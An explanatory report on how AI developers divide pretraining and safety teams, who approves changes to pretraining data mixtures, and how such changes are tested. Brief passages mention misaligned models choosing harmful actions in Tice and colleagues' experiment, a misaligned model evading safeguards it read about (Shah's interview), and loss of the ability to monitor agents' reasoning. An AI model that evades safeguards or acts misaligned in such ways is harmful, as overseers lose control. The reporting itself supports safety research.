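# The separation of pretraining teams and safety teams at AI developers

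## Stages of training and the teams that run them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models in stages, usually with different teams for different stages. Pretraining teams choose the text a model first learns from and run the very large computation that trains the model on it. Safety teams teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, test it for dangerous abilities and watch for misuse after release. Most of the safety work comes after pretraining has finished.

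This division of labour matters for AI safety because some safety methods work by changing the pretraining data. A safety researcher who wants to use such a method on a commercial model may need the agreement of colleagues who have other goals for the same data. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how often this happens or how those colleagues decide. Developers describe their teams in job advertisements and technical reports, but they publish little about who makes the final decision.

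### From raw text to a released model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. A model has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, a computer shows the model a long stretch of text, has it guess each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely next time. According to Lambert's lecture slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and developers gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much text as they use.

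Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge but doesn't teach it to respond like an assistant. Lambert shows this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with only pretraining completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to list the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might. A version with further training gave only Bush's name and the dates of his term.

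Midtraining comes next at many developers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller and more carefully selected body of text. The term has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) provisionally defines it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised material such as code, mathematics and instructions with ordinary pretraining text. Researchers disagree about whether it is a separate stage. The most detailed recent example is the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six models whose data and code the team released. For the largest model, midtraining raised the amount of text it can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000, and shifted the training material towards long documents,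 reasoning, code and records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

These two stages produce the base model. Everything done to it afterwards is post-training, which has two main parts.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts together with the responses they would like the model to give. As in pretraining, the model predicts the next token, but only its predictions of the response count towards the score. This turns a base model into one that answers questions. By Lambert's count, the number of examples grew from about 10,000 for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 to about a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe, in 2024.

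In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of imitating example answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the older variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people (or, increasingly, other AI systems) compare pairs of responses, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which one they would prefer. The main model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In the newer variant, a program checks the answer directly, for example by running tests on code. Many open projects use a substitute that needs less computing power, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the preferred and rejected responses without a reward model.

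The order of these steps can vary. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of its largest model, each specializing in an area such as search or scientific reasoning. It merged the copies into one model and only then ran supervised fine-tuning to fix gaps found in testing.

Evaluation measures a model during or after training. Developers measure capability throughout training, partly to catch a run that is going wrong. Safety testing tends to happen near the end. The K2 Team describes checking safety in the last stage of its process, along with making the model run efficiently. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes testing, before a release, whether the model follows the company's usage policy, whether it treats different groups and viewpoints consistently, and whether it gives real help to someone attempting a cyberattack or building a chemical,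 biological or nuclear weapon.

Deployment filters work on a model already in use, without changing its parameters. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, separate versions of its Claude model that check conversations as they happen for particular kinds of abuse. When a classifier detects an apparent attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions that steer the main model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

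### The data mixture and the size of each stage

The data mixture is the list of text sources used in pretraining, with each source's share of the tokens and the filters the developer applies. Midtraining has a data mixture too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models to find out whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves. Their midtraining mixture held 25 billion tokens of long web documents (50%), 24 billion from ClimbMix, a higher-quality collection (48%), and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions (2%).

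A developer can change a mixture by removing text or adding it, and the same experiment did both. For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining text (46.5 billion tokens), and replaced them with repeated documents that had passed the filter. For two others, they kept all the text and added synthetic documents (text written by AI models for the purpose) amounting to about 1% of the total. One of these models got stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, and the other got stories and articles about AI systems behaving badly. The researchers report that the documents about good behavior made the resulting model markedly less likely to choose harmful actions in a questionnaire.

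The table compares this one per cent with the other stages, for this experiment and for the largest K2-Horizon model. Each percentage is a share of the three stages' total.

| | Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | *K2-Horizon*, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 billion tokens (90.3%) | 15.1 trillion (87.1%) |
| Midtraining | 50 billion (9.0%) | 1.9 trillion (11.0%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 4 billion (0.7%) | 330 billion (1.9%) |
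| 1% of pretraining, for comparison | 5 billion | 151 billion |

In the experiment, then, an addition of 1% to pretraining comes to 5 billion tokens, more than the whole of supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figure is generous, too, since it covers two passes through the same examples. Those examples included 2.15 million conversations, of which about 150,000, or 7%, concerned safety. (The count leaves out a DPO step on 270,000 pairs of responses.)

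The comparison does not hold for every model. For the largest K2-Horizon model, 1% of the pretraining text is less than half of the fine-tuning text, because the K2 Team used far more fine-tuning data than was normal a few years ago. For its 7-billion-parameter model, the two amounts are nearly equal, at 220 billion and 250 billion tokens respectively. Pretraining is close to nine-tenths of the text in both columns. Midtraining also has a similar share elsewhere. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models had 8 trillion tokens of general pretraining and 1 trillion of midtraining.

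Token counts are a poor measure of the effort a training stage takes, and a worse measure of its influence on the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own practice material, so the stage adds little to a count of the text developers supply, yet it can take weeks. Lambert cites an open run for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, that used 224 processors for about 28 days and was still improving when the team had to stop. A small amount of text used late in training may also change behaviour as much as a larger amount used earlier, or more.

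A safety researcher who asks for 1% of the pretraining mixture is asking for a small share of another team's budget, but also for a great deal of text. Tice and colleagues generated roughly 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents for their whole study, counting both good and bad examples. One per cent of the pretraining text for the K2 Team's largest model would be nearly fourteen times that.

### What the teams do

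Pretraining teams work mainly on data, architecture, scaling and infrastructure. Of these, data work is what affects the mix of training data. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Tokens*, a job advertisement for the team that handles pretraining data, lists "optimizing pretraining data mixes" and evaluating possible new sources among the areas of work. Google DeepMind has advertised for an engineer on the pretraining data team of Gemini, its main model family, to design the trial runs that precede a data change to the model. OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding (MM)* describes a separate team that filters images, audio and video, removes duplicates and converts the result into tokens.

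The other three jobs are architecture, scaling and infrastructure. Architecture is the design of the network. Scaling is the study of how performance changes as the model, the data and the computing power grow. It matters a lot because repeating full-size runs to find the right settings would be too expensive. The K2 Team, for instance, set its learning rates (how far each step adjusts the parameters) by a rule fitted across models of different sizes, and chose its data mixture by predicting benchmark scores at full scale. Infrastructure means keeping thousands of processors working on one job for weeks. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* lists designing for hardware faults and comparing the efficiency of different network designs as sample projects. Some developers give all of this work to one team. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* describes a single Training team that is responsible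 for producing the company's language models and for research on their architecture, datasets and optimisation.

Safety staff are a looser category. Some train the model to refuse harmful requests and handle delicate ones sensibly. Anthropic's Safeguards team does this with the company's fine-tuning teams, for example by proposing changes to the reward models. Others research alignment, which means making a model's aims match what its developers intend, including for models more capable than today's. The topics in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* include supervising systems that outperform their supervisors and deliberately creating misaligned models to study how misalignment arises.

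A third kind of work is adversarial. Red-teamers attack a model, or try to talk it into misbehaving, before outsiders do. Dangerous-capability evaluation is closely related, but measures what the model could do for a competent wrongdoer if its refusals failed. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* assigns this measurement to the Preparedness team, which also keeps safeguards for future threats on schedule. Staff also monitor live traffic for patterns that no single conversation would reveal, such as a coordinated influence campaign.

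Team names and boundaries differ between companies, which can divide the work among more than two teams. OpenAI separates post-training from safety. Its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* describes a team that prepares models for ChatGPT and other products, and OpenAI lists this team apart from Safety Systems, the department that covers evaluations, safeguards, red teaming and deployment decisions. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* describes a Gemini Safety group that develops safety training for the model and works with a separate AGI Safety team and a separate post-training organisation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's.) In April 2026 Anthropic's *Join our team* listed separate openings under the names Tokens, Pre-training, Pretraining Scaling, Production Model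 Post-Training, Alignment Science, Frontier Red Team and Safeguards.

The most important exception is OpenAI, where the official remit of some safety staff includes pretraining. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* advertises a place on a team that belongs to Safety Systems but works on base models. The work includes designing data selection methods that reduce later risk, and intervening during pretraining and midtraining to make post-training easier. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, another safety group there works with pretraining staff, among others, to get safety measures into large training runs.

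A job advertisement is good evidence that a company wants a job done, but weak evidence about authority, since a person can be assigned to design a data intervention and still need someone else's approval to use it in the main training run. The main questions about the separation of teams are who at a developer may change the data mixture, and whether that affects which safety methods people there try.

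It is harder to establish whether the separation of teams explains why safety researchers favour post-training, because there are other possible explanations. They could favour it because experiments there cost less and finish sooner, or because the methods work well enough. In that case, giving them control of the pretraining data mixture would change little. But if they have promising ideas for the pretraining data and cannot get them into a training run, the separation is part of the explanation.

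## Who controls the pretraining data at each developer

No large AI developer has publicly disclosed who approves changes to its data mixture. Job advertisements, executives' titles and the contributor lists in some technical reports often show which team prepares the pretraining data. That team's stated purpose is usually to make models more capable.

The table grades the public evidence. "Stated" means the company or one of its senior staff has said so, "reported" means journalists have, and "inferred" means the wording of a document suggests it.

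| Developer | Who prepares the pretraining data | Whom safety staff report to | Who approves a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teams in its Foundations organisation (stated) | A head of safety (stated), who reports to a vice president of research and safety (reported) | Unknown; the Training team around 2024 (inferred) |
| Google DeepMind | A pretraining data team for Gemini (stated) | The head of a joint safety and alignment organisation, as of 2024 (stated) | Unknown |
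| Anthropic | The Tokens team (stated) | The chief science officer, for alignment research in 2024 (reported) | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; possibly Elon Musk (inferred) |
| DeepSeek | Research and engineering staff (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |

### OpenAI

OpenAI has described its teams in more detail than its competitors have. It lists most of its data work under an organisation called Foundations and most of its safety work under Safety Systems.

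Several Foundations teams at OpenAI handle text before a model is trained on it. *Full-Stack SWE, Data Acquisition (Foundations)* describes a team that collects all the training data and runs GPTBot, the company's web crawler. *Program Manager, Foundations Data and Operations* describes a team that also runs the crawler, manages data partnerships and helps researchers build the training datasets. These may be one team that was renamed.

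OpenAI's Data Understanding team probably has the most direct influence on the pretraining mixture. In May 2026 the company advertised for someone to develop methods to "select, combine, and transform" pretraining data, create datasets that improve the model's capabilities, and run experiments on how the choice of data affects its later behaviour. The advertisement, *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026), lists thoughtfulness about AI's impact only as a "nice to have" qualification, with privacy, provenance and data quality as examples. A researcher in this job could study whether some kinds of text make a model more dangerous, but the job doesn't require it.

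OpenAI divided the work in a similar way for earlier models. According to its job advertisement *Research Engineer, Data Processing (Foundations)*, which has since closed, a Pre-training Data Processing team built the dataset for GPT-4o with the groups responsible for data acquisition, data quality and multimodal data (images and audio as well as text). With that many groups involved, a safety researcher might struggle to find the person who could approve a proposal.

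The best clue to who controlled the data mixture at OpenAI is its advertisement for the Training team, which it made responsible for "integrating these techniques", meaning its new work on architecture, datasets and optimisation. If the people who assemble the model also decide what goes into it, the Training team controlled the mixture. This is only an inference, and it may be out of date, because the advertisement lists GPT-4o and o1-mini as recent work and so was probably written around 2024.

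OpenAI's Safety Systems has some control over training data. OpenAI says the Agent Safety team within Safety Systems creates training environments and data that teach AI agents to make better decisions in high-stakes situations. Another Safety Systems job listing, *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, includes putting new methods into the company's "core model training". That phrase could cover pretraining, but the listing's research topics, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training (training a model on attempts to make it misbehave), belong mainly to post-training.

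According to OpenAI, its Preparedness team sets targets for reducing the most severe risks and works with other staff to meet them. Even the Pretraining Safety team, whose job is to design safer pretraining data, has a remit to collaborate with Training that does not include the power to approve or refuse.

OpenAI changed the chain of command above its safety teams in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarises a report by Wired, which had seen a memo from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams, would replace him for the time being and report to Mia Glaese, who moved from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Chen's reason was that safety had become harder to coordinate because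 the company was training models faster and releasing them sooner. He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) treats the change as a merger of the safety and research functions. The merger could help safety staff influence pretraining data, because if a data team turns down a safety researcher's request, the researcher's chain of command now leads to Glaese, who has standing in research and can argue the case there. It could also hurt them, because Glaese answers for research too, which gives her a reason to refuse anything that makes the model less capable. It isn't public whether the pretraining teams report to her. If they don't, a disagreement between them and the safety teams would presumably go up to Chen.

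In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson cited in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Both sides agree that different senior people handle different risks, but they dispute whether a team still exists. In July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* had reported that OpenAI still employed a head of preparedness, hired earlier that year.

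Part of this arrangement already existed in April 2025, when an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, that several teams shared the preparedness work. OpenAI had also just put its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff that decided what measures a model's risks called for. Above it, the Safety and Security Committee advised the board on critical safety decisions. Either body could in principle ask for a change to the pretraining data, but no case of this is publicly known, and OpenAI has presented both mainly as judges of risks and safeguards.

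One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was impossible to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. If so, much may have depended on which safety researchers knew which pretraining researchers, and job advertisements don't show those relationships.

This kind of informal influence disappears when people leave, and many have left. Besides Heidecke, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and chaired the Safety Advisory Group.

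In October 2026 OpenAI also dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the first author of a 2023 paper on teaching models human preferences during pretraining, and one of the few safety researchers known for work on that stage. The reasons for the dismissals are disputed, and neither side has linked them to pretraining. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the researchers' safety concerns played any part. Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

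### Google DeepMind

Sebastian Borgeaud was a pretraining lead for Gemini 3, which Google released in late 2025. Google has not published how the pretraining leads, the pretraining data team and Gemini's overall leads divide decisions about the data mixture.

The company's safety researchers belong to two main groups. Gemini Safety develops the safety training for models Google is about to release. The AGI Safety and Alignment team works on severe harms from AI, with more capable future systems in mind. Like Anthropic's alignment researchers, its members study how to supervise models that outperform their supervisors, and they try to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. They also help write and implement the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on dangerous capabilities.

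In 2024 both groups were part of one organisation under Anca Dragan. In early 2025 Dragan also led the AGI team with Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its executive sponsor at the time. So the AGI team had a senior advocate, and its work was not cut off from the people training Gemini.

The team had more freedom over its research than over the product. Members mostly chose their own projects, as long as they could convince Shah that a project would help and find enough colleagues to work on it. They favoured research that Google would eventually want to use in its models. Using it in Gemini would still need the agreement of people outside the team, though this is an inference from how the groups are organised. By the team's own, presumably favourable, account, its leaders escalate when another part of the company blocks something important.

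Shah gave his view of what should be in the pretraining data in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that runs a podcast. He said that two or three years earlier, people in the field liked the idea of adding text about alignment to pretraining, because a model that knew more about the subject would be more useful for alignment research. Opinion had since moved, he said, towards filtering such text out. One reason is that a model that has read less about malicious AI is less likely to take on that character after poor post-training or an unfortunate prompt. The other is that a misaligned model could evade safeguards more easily if it had read about them in detail.

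Shah said he was speaking only for himself, and he used the example to explain why he dislikes binding commitments. A company that had promised three years ago to add alignment text would now be bound to do what he considers a mistake. The example is also a reason to be cautious about giving safety staff fixed rights over the mixture, since their advice has already reversed once. It is unknown whether anyone at Google acted on either piece of advice.

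### Anthropic

Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic, was its head of pretraining in 2024 and managed more than 40 people. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded on 30 May that year, he said that he was in charge only of pretraining, which in many cases had taken perhaps 99% of the computing power. Separate "fine-tuning teams" took over afterwards. He did not say who decided the data mixture, but the Tokens team, which is on the pretraining side, works on it.

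This fits the premise that capability-focused staff control the data, but Joseph also spent most of the interview defending Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy. Under the version then in force, Anthropic defined capabilities it considered too dangerous to develop without protections, such as enabling an amateur to make a weapon that could kill many people. It tested for early signs of them and specified the precautions required before training or releasing a more dangerous model.

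Joseph gave a commercial argument for the policy. Once it applies, the company cannot sell a model that it cannot make safe enough, so safety teams face the same pressure to deliver as product teams. He also thought the policy could win over people who doubt that AI will ever be catastrophically dangerous, because the strict precautions start only when tests find a dangerous ability. He added that his job was to work within the policy, not to design it, and that colleagues knew it better.

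His support for the policy is evidence against a split between one camp interested in safety and an opposing camp interested in performance. It is weaker evidence about the data mixture. A co-founder is unlikely to attack his company's flagship policy on a podcast, and the policy covers which models Anthropic may train or release and under what protection, not which documents they learn from. Someone could sincerely support it and still refuse to include 1% synthetic text in a pretraining run, for example because the models from the trial runs were worse at coding. Anthropic has also rewritten the policy since. In a later 80,000 Hours episode with Shah, recorded before the third version came out, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that this version mostly dropped the word "commitment".

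Anthropic gave responsibility for its Responsible Scaling Policy to people with a background in scaling models. Sam McCandlish was the first Responsible Scaling Officer, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Both are co-founders, and both co-wrote a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic in May 2024, and TechCrunch, citing an unnamed source, said he would report to Kaplan.

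That would make Kaplan a plausible person to settle a dispute between alignment researchers and the pretraining team, at least in 2024. No public source confirms that he did, and Anthropic has not published who would settle one today.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta gave its most detailed public account of pretraining data in its 2024 paper on Llama 3. The company removed websites likely to contain unsafe content or large amounts of personal information, including those that counted as harmful under its own safety standards. It is unclear from the paper whether safety staff chose the filters or the data team applied general company rules without them.

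In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI teams as Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, previously the head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Meta has not disclosed who below Wang controls the pretraining data mixture, or how safety staff can object to it.

The clearest evidence about who controls xAI's pretraining data is an announcement by its founder, Elon Musk. In June 2025 he said on X that the company would use its Grok model to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correcting errors and filling gaps, and would then retrain on the result. Chief executives rarely announce plans for pretraining data themselves, and Musk's announcement suggests that major decisions about the data could come from him. It is not known whether xAI's staff carried out the plan. In its documentation for Grok 4, the company reported filtering the training data for quality and safety,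 but did not say which team did it.

Chinese developers publish a lot about their models but very little about their management. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model lists contributors under research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, with no heading for safety. Researchers and engineers presumably chose the pretraining text, but the report does not identify which of them did.

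In China, compliance staff may have had some influence, because the state regulates part of the pretraining data. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies offering generative AI to the public should sample each data source before using it and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. This includes political content the government forbids, violence and discrimination. Someone at each company has to be able to show that it meets the standard, so that person has a reason to intervene in the pretraining data. Safety researchers in San Francisco or London lack that reason, though their purpose is quite different from that of compliance staff.

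### What lists of contributors add

Technical reports sometimes credit people for specific parts of a model, and readers can use these credits to check what the team names suggest. The most useful list is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which groups staff under headings such as pretraining or reinforcement learning and alignment, and gives titles to the leaders of each part.

The pretraining leaders included Nick Ryder, for architecture and data, and Qiming Yuan, for finding and processing the dataset. The safety leaders were under reinforcement learning and alignment, where Heidecke was one of two leads for refusals and model safety and Leike was one of two for alignment. Wojciech Zaremba had senior roles on both sides, as manager of the dataset team and lead for the human data used in later training.

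But several people who worked on safety also have credits for pretraining data, including Agarwal, Todor Markov and Lilian Weng, who later became head of safety systems. All three co-wrote a 2022 paper on classifiers for detecting undesirable content, such as sexual or hateful text. OpenAI used classifiers and a word list to reduce the amount of erotic text in GPT-4's pretraining data. The three probably earned their credits by helping to build that filter. If so, safety staff influenced one kind of content, and other people chose the rest of the mixture.

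Later author lists are less informative. OpenAI reported reusing a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biological knowledge and other harmful text from the pretraining data for gpt-oss, two models whose parameters it released in 2025. The author list is alphabetical and gives no roles, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety staff designed the filter, approved it or had no part in it.

Google's reports also became less specific about roles. Its 2023 report on the first Gemini models named leads for data and a separate lead for safety, while its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people without describing their roles. Meta's Llama 3 paper lists core contributors, who worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration, separately from other contributors, but does not give anyone's role. Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 did not credit individuals.

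Even a detailed list is limited evidence of authority. Credits are given for work done, so if an executive rejected a proposed dataset, neither the executive nor the researcher who proposed it would be credited. Titles also go out of date quickly. Heidecke, Leike, Weng and Agarwal, safety staff named above from the GPT-4 list, have left OpenAI.

Outsiders could learn more from an audit than from another list of names. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah recommended giving third-party evaluators enough access to examine a company's practices in detail and publish a redacted account. Evaluators with that access could check the record of a recent change to the data mixture to see who approved it.

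## How a change to the data mixture is approved

Commercial developers keep records of these decisions private, so the best public guide to the procedure is Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team tested its choices of text, and the institute released the data and code. Closed developers probably follow a similar procedure, with more people and far more computing power.

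### From proposal to main run

A change begins as a proposal to add a source, remove one or alter its share. The Olmo team built a pretraining mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens from about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, and it could also repeat documents it rated highly. Some additions served later stages of training. The team converted scientific PDFs into plain text because long documents help a model learn to handle long inputs, and it put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. A safety researcher makes the same kind of argument when proposing to change the data to make post-training easier.

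The proposed change then goes through trial runs. For midtraining, individual researchers tested single sources in quick experiments, and the team then tested whole candidate mixtures centrally, in what Ettinger and colleagues call integration tests. These tests matter because a source that looks useful by itself can make a mixture worse, for example by taking up tokens that would otherwise go to more valuable data.

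Trial runs are much smaller than the main pretraining run. The largest of the Olmo team's small-scale experiments trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The biggest Olmo 3 model has 32 times as many parameters and was pretrained on 55 times as much text, so its main run took very roughly 1,800 times the computation. The team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model.

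Models this small are hard to test, because they do no better than chance on many questions in maths, code and multiple-choice knowledge. The Olmo team got round this by measuring how probable the model finds the correct answer, whether or not it would give that answer. The measure is called bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model assigns to the correct answer) ÷ (length of the answer in bytes)

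Suppose the correct answer is 4 bytes long and a model assigns it a probability of 1 in 16. That probability equals 4 bits, and dividing by 4 bytes gives a score of 1, where lower is better. If a new mixture raises the probability to 1 in 4, the score falls to 0.5. Neither model would usually answer correctly, but researchers can already see from the score that the new mixture helped.

Researchers also watch the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, but it is a poor basis for choosing between mixtures. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an earlier model from the same institute, compares two mixtures in a controlled test and warns that a lower loss may only mean that the text is easier to learn. The newer mixture scored better on all three benchmarks, especially MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The OLMoE team attributed this to DCLM-Baseline,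 a dataset it had borrowed from other researchers, who had run a series of experiments to select text for its effect on MMLU and similar tests.

A team that selects text by benchmark scores gets a model that does well on those benchmarks, but the team has no assurance about anything it didn't measure. Proposals that sound sensible can also fail without anyone knowing why. The OLMoE team tried adding Reddit posts and a collection of instruction-following tasks called FLAN, found no consistent gain, and wrote that it had no strong intuition about the reason.

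The Olmo 3 team chose its benchmarks by gathering 23,000 scores from 70 models made by others and grouping together the tests that ranked those models in a similar order. It adjusted the groups by hand, then removed or set aside tests whose results were too noisy to support a decision. It gave priority to science, medical and laboratory knowledge, maths and code.

The integration tests for midtraining had one more criterion, which the report calls "post-trainability". The team checked how good a base model each candidate mixture produced and how well that model responded to later training. This matters to safety researchers because a data team that already judges its work by the results of a later stage could add a safety test at the same point without changing much else.

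The team has to freeze the mixture at some stage. Developers say little about when, but changing it halfway through the main run would produce a model that no trial run had tested. Other settings are more flexible. The Olmo team planned the learning rate of its 7-billion-parameter model for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half of the schedule so that the full run covered 5.93 trillion. It stopped training its larger model early, at 5.5 trillion.

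The main run for the larger model took 9.5 days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024. At the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, that comes to about $2 million, far less than a leading commercial model costs. The team then did two parallel midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens each, merged them and evaluated the result, all in about a day and a half. A team can therefore change the midtraining mixture much later than the pretraining mixture.

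The tables that compare the finished base models cover maths, code, multiple-choice knowledge and question answering, plus four benchmarks that the team did not look at before release. None of these tests measures safety. A procedure like this could show that a change intended to make the model safer does not lower its scores, but it would not show the benefit. Leaving out safety is reasonable for a small open model that is unlikely to be dangerous, but it would be less reasonable for a frontier model.

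### How closed developers may differ

The fullest public account from inside a closed developer is an interview Sebastian Borgeaud, the Gemini 3 pretraining lead, gave the MAD Podcast. According to TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, an unofficial summary with long quotations, he said that 150 to 200 people work on pretraining day to day, across data, model design, infrastructure and evaluation. He called coordinating them "actually quite complicated".

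With that many people proposing changes, Borgeaud's team has to ration them. He said the team had "a certain budget of complexity" and a limit on how much research risk it could build up before things went wrong. The team often does not use the best-performing version of an idea, because "we'd rather trade off some performance for a slightly lower complexity version". An improvement that makes everyone else's work harder can slow the whole project.

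Borgeaud's team already gives up performance for simplicity, which is evidence that pretraining teams don't care only about benchmark scores. But simplicity helps the pretraining team itself, and a safety change would often add complexity. Synthetic documents, for instance, need a system to write them, a check on their quality and someone to maintain both. A pretraining team would accept a small filter more easily than a large new dataset, even if the two had the same effect on safety.

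Borgeaud also said that evaluations of small models have to predict how a large one will perform, both before and after later training. The Olmo team's approach is similar, but Google DeepMind relies on tests it has built itself, because public benchmarks leak into training data. Outsiders don't know what those tests cover, which could include safety. The public version of the Olmo procedure leaves safety out, but we can infer little about Gemini from that.

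Borgeaud seemed to disagree on the merits with proposals to filter out all harmful material. He argued that a model has to encounter such material to recognise it and avoid producing it. He also thinks the field is moving from plentiful to scarce data. If so, losing a tenth of the text to a filter will matter more than it did a few years ago, and good synthetic text may become more welcome.

Gemini also seems to improve in small steps. According to gdymind, who took notes at a Q&A with the Gemini team at a 2025 conference, the gains in Gemini 3 came from combining many ideas, each worth perhaps 3%, 5% or 8%, after many small-scale experiments. These are one attendee's notes and the percentages are loose. But if they are about right, a safety change that made the model a few per cent worse could cancel out an improvement that several colleagues had spent months on.

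Closed developers have other reasons to depart from the Olmo sequence. They can afford larger trial runs, they have lawyers and privacy staff who may need to check a new source, and their products have release dates. Senior managers can presumably also overrule the procedure.

### Who gains and who answers for a failed run

No large developer has published its criteria for judging pretraining staff, so the argument from incentives is an inference. It rests mainly on job advertisements, such as one in which OpenAI asked for datasets that improve its models' capabilities, and on the benchmarks that open projects use. If managers judge pretraining staff by such measures, they have little to gain from a data change that makes the model safer.

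If the change works, the finished model gives fewer bad answers, but this benefit appears months later. By then, post-training has altered the model so much that it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. Safety staff are likely to get the credit, while the pretraining team's own metrics stay the same or get slightly worse.

If the change weakens the base model, the pretraining team has to explain why. A weak base model makes everyone's later work harder, and training it may have used thousands of processors for weeks. The safety researcher who proposed the change doesn't run the training and is held less responsible. A careful pretraining lead could reject the proposal for this reason alone, even if they sincerely care about safety.

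Anyone outside the pretraining team faces the same difficulty, including colleagues who want more text in a less common language, so the argument does not show a bias against safety in particular. Pretraining staff also suffer if a model fails its safety tests and the company delays the release, as Nick Joseph argued in defence of Anthropic's policy. But they can usually expect post-training to fix the problem, which weakens their incentive to prevent it.

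Capability researchers may care about safety too. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah said Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety. He said that, with about one exception, they named an improvement in capabilities, such as the release of GPT-4. The people who see new capabilities first may therefore be among the easier ones to persuade. But a researcher who worries about AI may still be unwilling to accept a lower score on a benchmark that their manager reads every week.

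### A worked example

This example is illustrative. I͏ts numbers are invented, though they are loosely based on the results that Tice and colleagues reported.

A safety researcher proposes to fill 1% of the pretraining mixture with synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. In a trial run, the share of misaligned answers (those in which the model chooses a harmful action) falls from 40% to 10%, and benchmark scores fall by up to 4 points. This example assumes the full 4-point loss to keep the arithmetic simple.

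Under one possible rule, the team considers only capability and accepts a change if it lowers the score by no more than 1 point, about the size of the noise in the tests. The team would refuse this change even if misaligned answers fell to zero.

Another rule weighs both effects. Let *w* be the number of benchmark points the company would give up to remove one percentage point of misaligned answers. The change reduces misaligned answers by 30 percentage points and lowers the benchmark score by 4 points, so its net value is 30*w* − 4, which is positive when *w* is more than about 0.13. The capability rule is equivalent to setting *w* to zero.

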